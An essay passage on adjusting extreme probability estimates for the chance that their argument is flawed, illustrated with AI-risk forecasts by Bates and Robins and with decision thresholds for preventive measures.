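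Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, staff get about 1–2% of doses wrong.

An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones, an error that rechecking the physics would not have caught.

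This calculation averages probabilities, weighted by the chance that the argument is sound. Averaging log odds would give a very different answer. With a weight of 1% on the 1% risk, it would raise an estimate of one in a million by only about a tenth. Averaging log odds would be a mistake here because the doubt is about whether the argument works at all.

When an estimate is already close to zero, uncertainty about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. Suppose someone gives a 99.9% chance of catastrophe, there is a 10% chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk is 20% if it is. The total risk is then about 92%.

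How much a less extreme estimate moves depends on the two guesses. With a 1% chance of error and a 1% risk if wrong, the skeptics' 0.12% rises only to 0.13%. With a 10% chance of error and a 5% risk if wrong, it rises to about 0.6%. The argument is therefore much stronger against someone who says one in a million than against the skeptics.

A second, independent argument for safety can greatly reduce the estimated risk. If two arguments each imply a risk of one in a million and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total risk is about two in a million. But two arguments about AI could easily share a mistaken assumption, in which case the second would reduce the estimate much less.

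### A survey with two headlines

The choice of average determined the headline figure in at least one published estimate, Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund's central estimate of the chance of catastrophe, if someone builds AGI, was 15%. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AGI to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers together gave 18.7%.

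Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying six answers, one from a randomly chosen respondent for each step. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were at least 50%. One low answer makes the whole product low, because the other answers can't exceed 100% and so can't raise it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1%, even if the sixth is at 100%.

Bates calculated the essay's headline figure of 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the results, expressed as odds. The ordinary mean of the same results was 9.65%, about six times as high. A minority of dangerous cases accounted for most of that ordinary mean, and they had less influence on the geometric mean. The 18.7% was higher still because it was based on averages that were also geometric means of odds, which tend to exceed ordinary averages when most answers are high.

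If the results represent different worlds we might live in, the ordinary mean is the right basis for a bet. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of about 2.5%, but someone who faced 1,000 such situations should expect about 200 catastrophes. The case for the geometric mean is stronger if the results are opinions to combine. But each simulated result mixes answers from different people, so it may not match anyone's opinion.

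Bates didn't want readers to focus on the 1.6% and argued that the spread mattered more than any average. The essay recommends putting more effort into finding out whether the real risk is high or low, which is good advice whichever average one prefers. The 1.6% still mattered for the contest, because the fund had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to cause a major change of direction, and the other average is well above 3%.

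### One forecaster's discounts

Liam Robins, a mathematics student, tried to correct his own estimate in public. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, went through eleven claims that would each give people a reason not to expect doom, and estimated how likely each was to be true. After he revised the post, this inside view gave a 37.5% chance of doom. He then multiplied it by three discounts:

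- 0.75, because earlier predictions of doom had failed;
- 0.2, because superforecasters thought the risk was very low;
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem worried.

Together, these discounts reduce the estimate to 9% of its original value, which gives 3.38%. Robins called them Bayes factors, but he multiplied the probability by them, and a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. Applying them to the odds would have given about 5%. The difference grows for higher estimates, and his method would reduce even a 100% probability of doom to 9%.

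Shapira questioned the discounts in a recorded debate, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. He pointed out that people would see a history without extinctions whether or not humanity was about to die out, so this history isn't evidence either way. Robins conceded that his first discount wasn't properly Bayesian. By the end he had weakened all three, to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and his estimate had risen to 8%. Shapira also noticed that the original result matched Robins's gut feeling of 3%. Robins replied that his gut feeling already reflected these considerations.

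A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) raised his inside view only slightly, to 42.22%, which would have given 3.8% with the old discounts. The rest of the increase, to 17.42%, came from dropping two discounts. He dropped the first partly because most earlier prophets of doom had little connection to the science they were warning about. He dropped the third because he now thought that officials and developers can miss a danger or proceed despite it, and because many people at AI companies were now giving warnings.

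He replaced the remaining discount with an average of probabilities. It put a 60% weight on the median superforecaster's 0.88% chance, by 2050, of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

Averaging log odds with the same weights would have given about 5%. Robins acknowledged that he could have used a logarithmic adjustment, and he called the 60% weight "largely arbitrary".

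Some evidence supported the direction of the discounts, but almost none supported their size. Superforecasters did give low estimates, and their record on other questions is a reason to listen to them. But nobody has measured their accuracy on extinction, and in 2022 they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The third discount was based on how worried insiders appeared to be, and that impression changed within a year. Robins was unusually open about his reasoning, so readers can see that the final figure depended more on his discounts than on the eleven estimates themselves.

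### When the adjustment changes a decision

A preventive measure is worth its cost, on expected losses alone, if the probability of catastrophe is higher than:

cost of the measure / (loss from the catastrophe × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a safety program costs 0.1% of what a catastrophe would destroy and removes a tenth of the risk. It is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%, so it is worthwhile at 80%, 40% or 17%. Now suppose a long pause in AI development also removes a tenth of the risk but costs 3% of what a catastrophe would destroy. The pause is worthwhile only if the risk is above 30%, which is true at 80% or 40% but not at 17%, so the decision depends on which scale the reader used to shrink the forecast.

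In the debate with Shapira, Robins said he would support many of the same policies whether the risk was 1%, 15% or 80%, including public funding for safety research and better cybersecurity at the leading AI companies. These policies are relatively cheap and would do some good even if the risk were low. A more precise estimate matters most for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on a small probability when the possible harm is enormous. One objection is that this would forbid almost anything, since anyone can invent a terrible enough outcome. The paper replies that the claimed risks from AI are far from tiny. That is true of the raw estimates, but shrinkage can change that. If the base rate is one in a million, averaging it equally with an estimate of 80% gives 40% on the probability scale and 0.2% on the log-odds scale. Even 0.2% would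 mean 16 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone, so a cheap precaution would still be worthwhile.

For timelines, the choice between moving a forecast and widening it can matter more than the choice of average. Suppose a government needs two years to build an emergency team, and thinks it should start now if AGI has at least a 10% chance of arriving within those two years. Using the figures in the earlier table, it would start now under the raw forecast, the mixture or the geometric average, but it would wait under the ordinary average, which gives a 6% chance.

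A single adjusted figure can also hide a reason to investigate further. A 17% estimate might be the average of two equally likely risks, 1% and 33%. The pause with a 30% threshold isn't worthwhile at 17% but would be at 33%, so it could be worth paying for research into which of the two risks is right before deciding.
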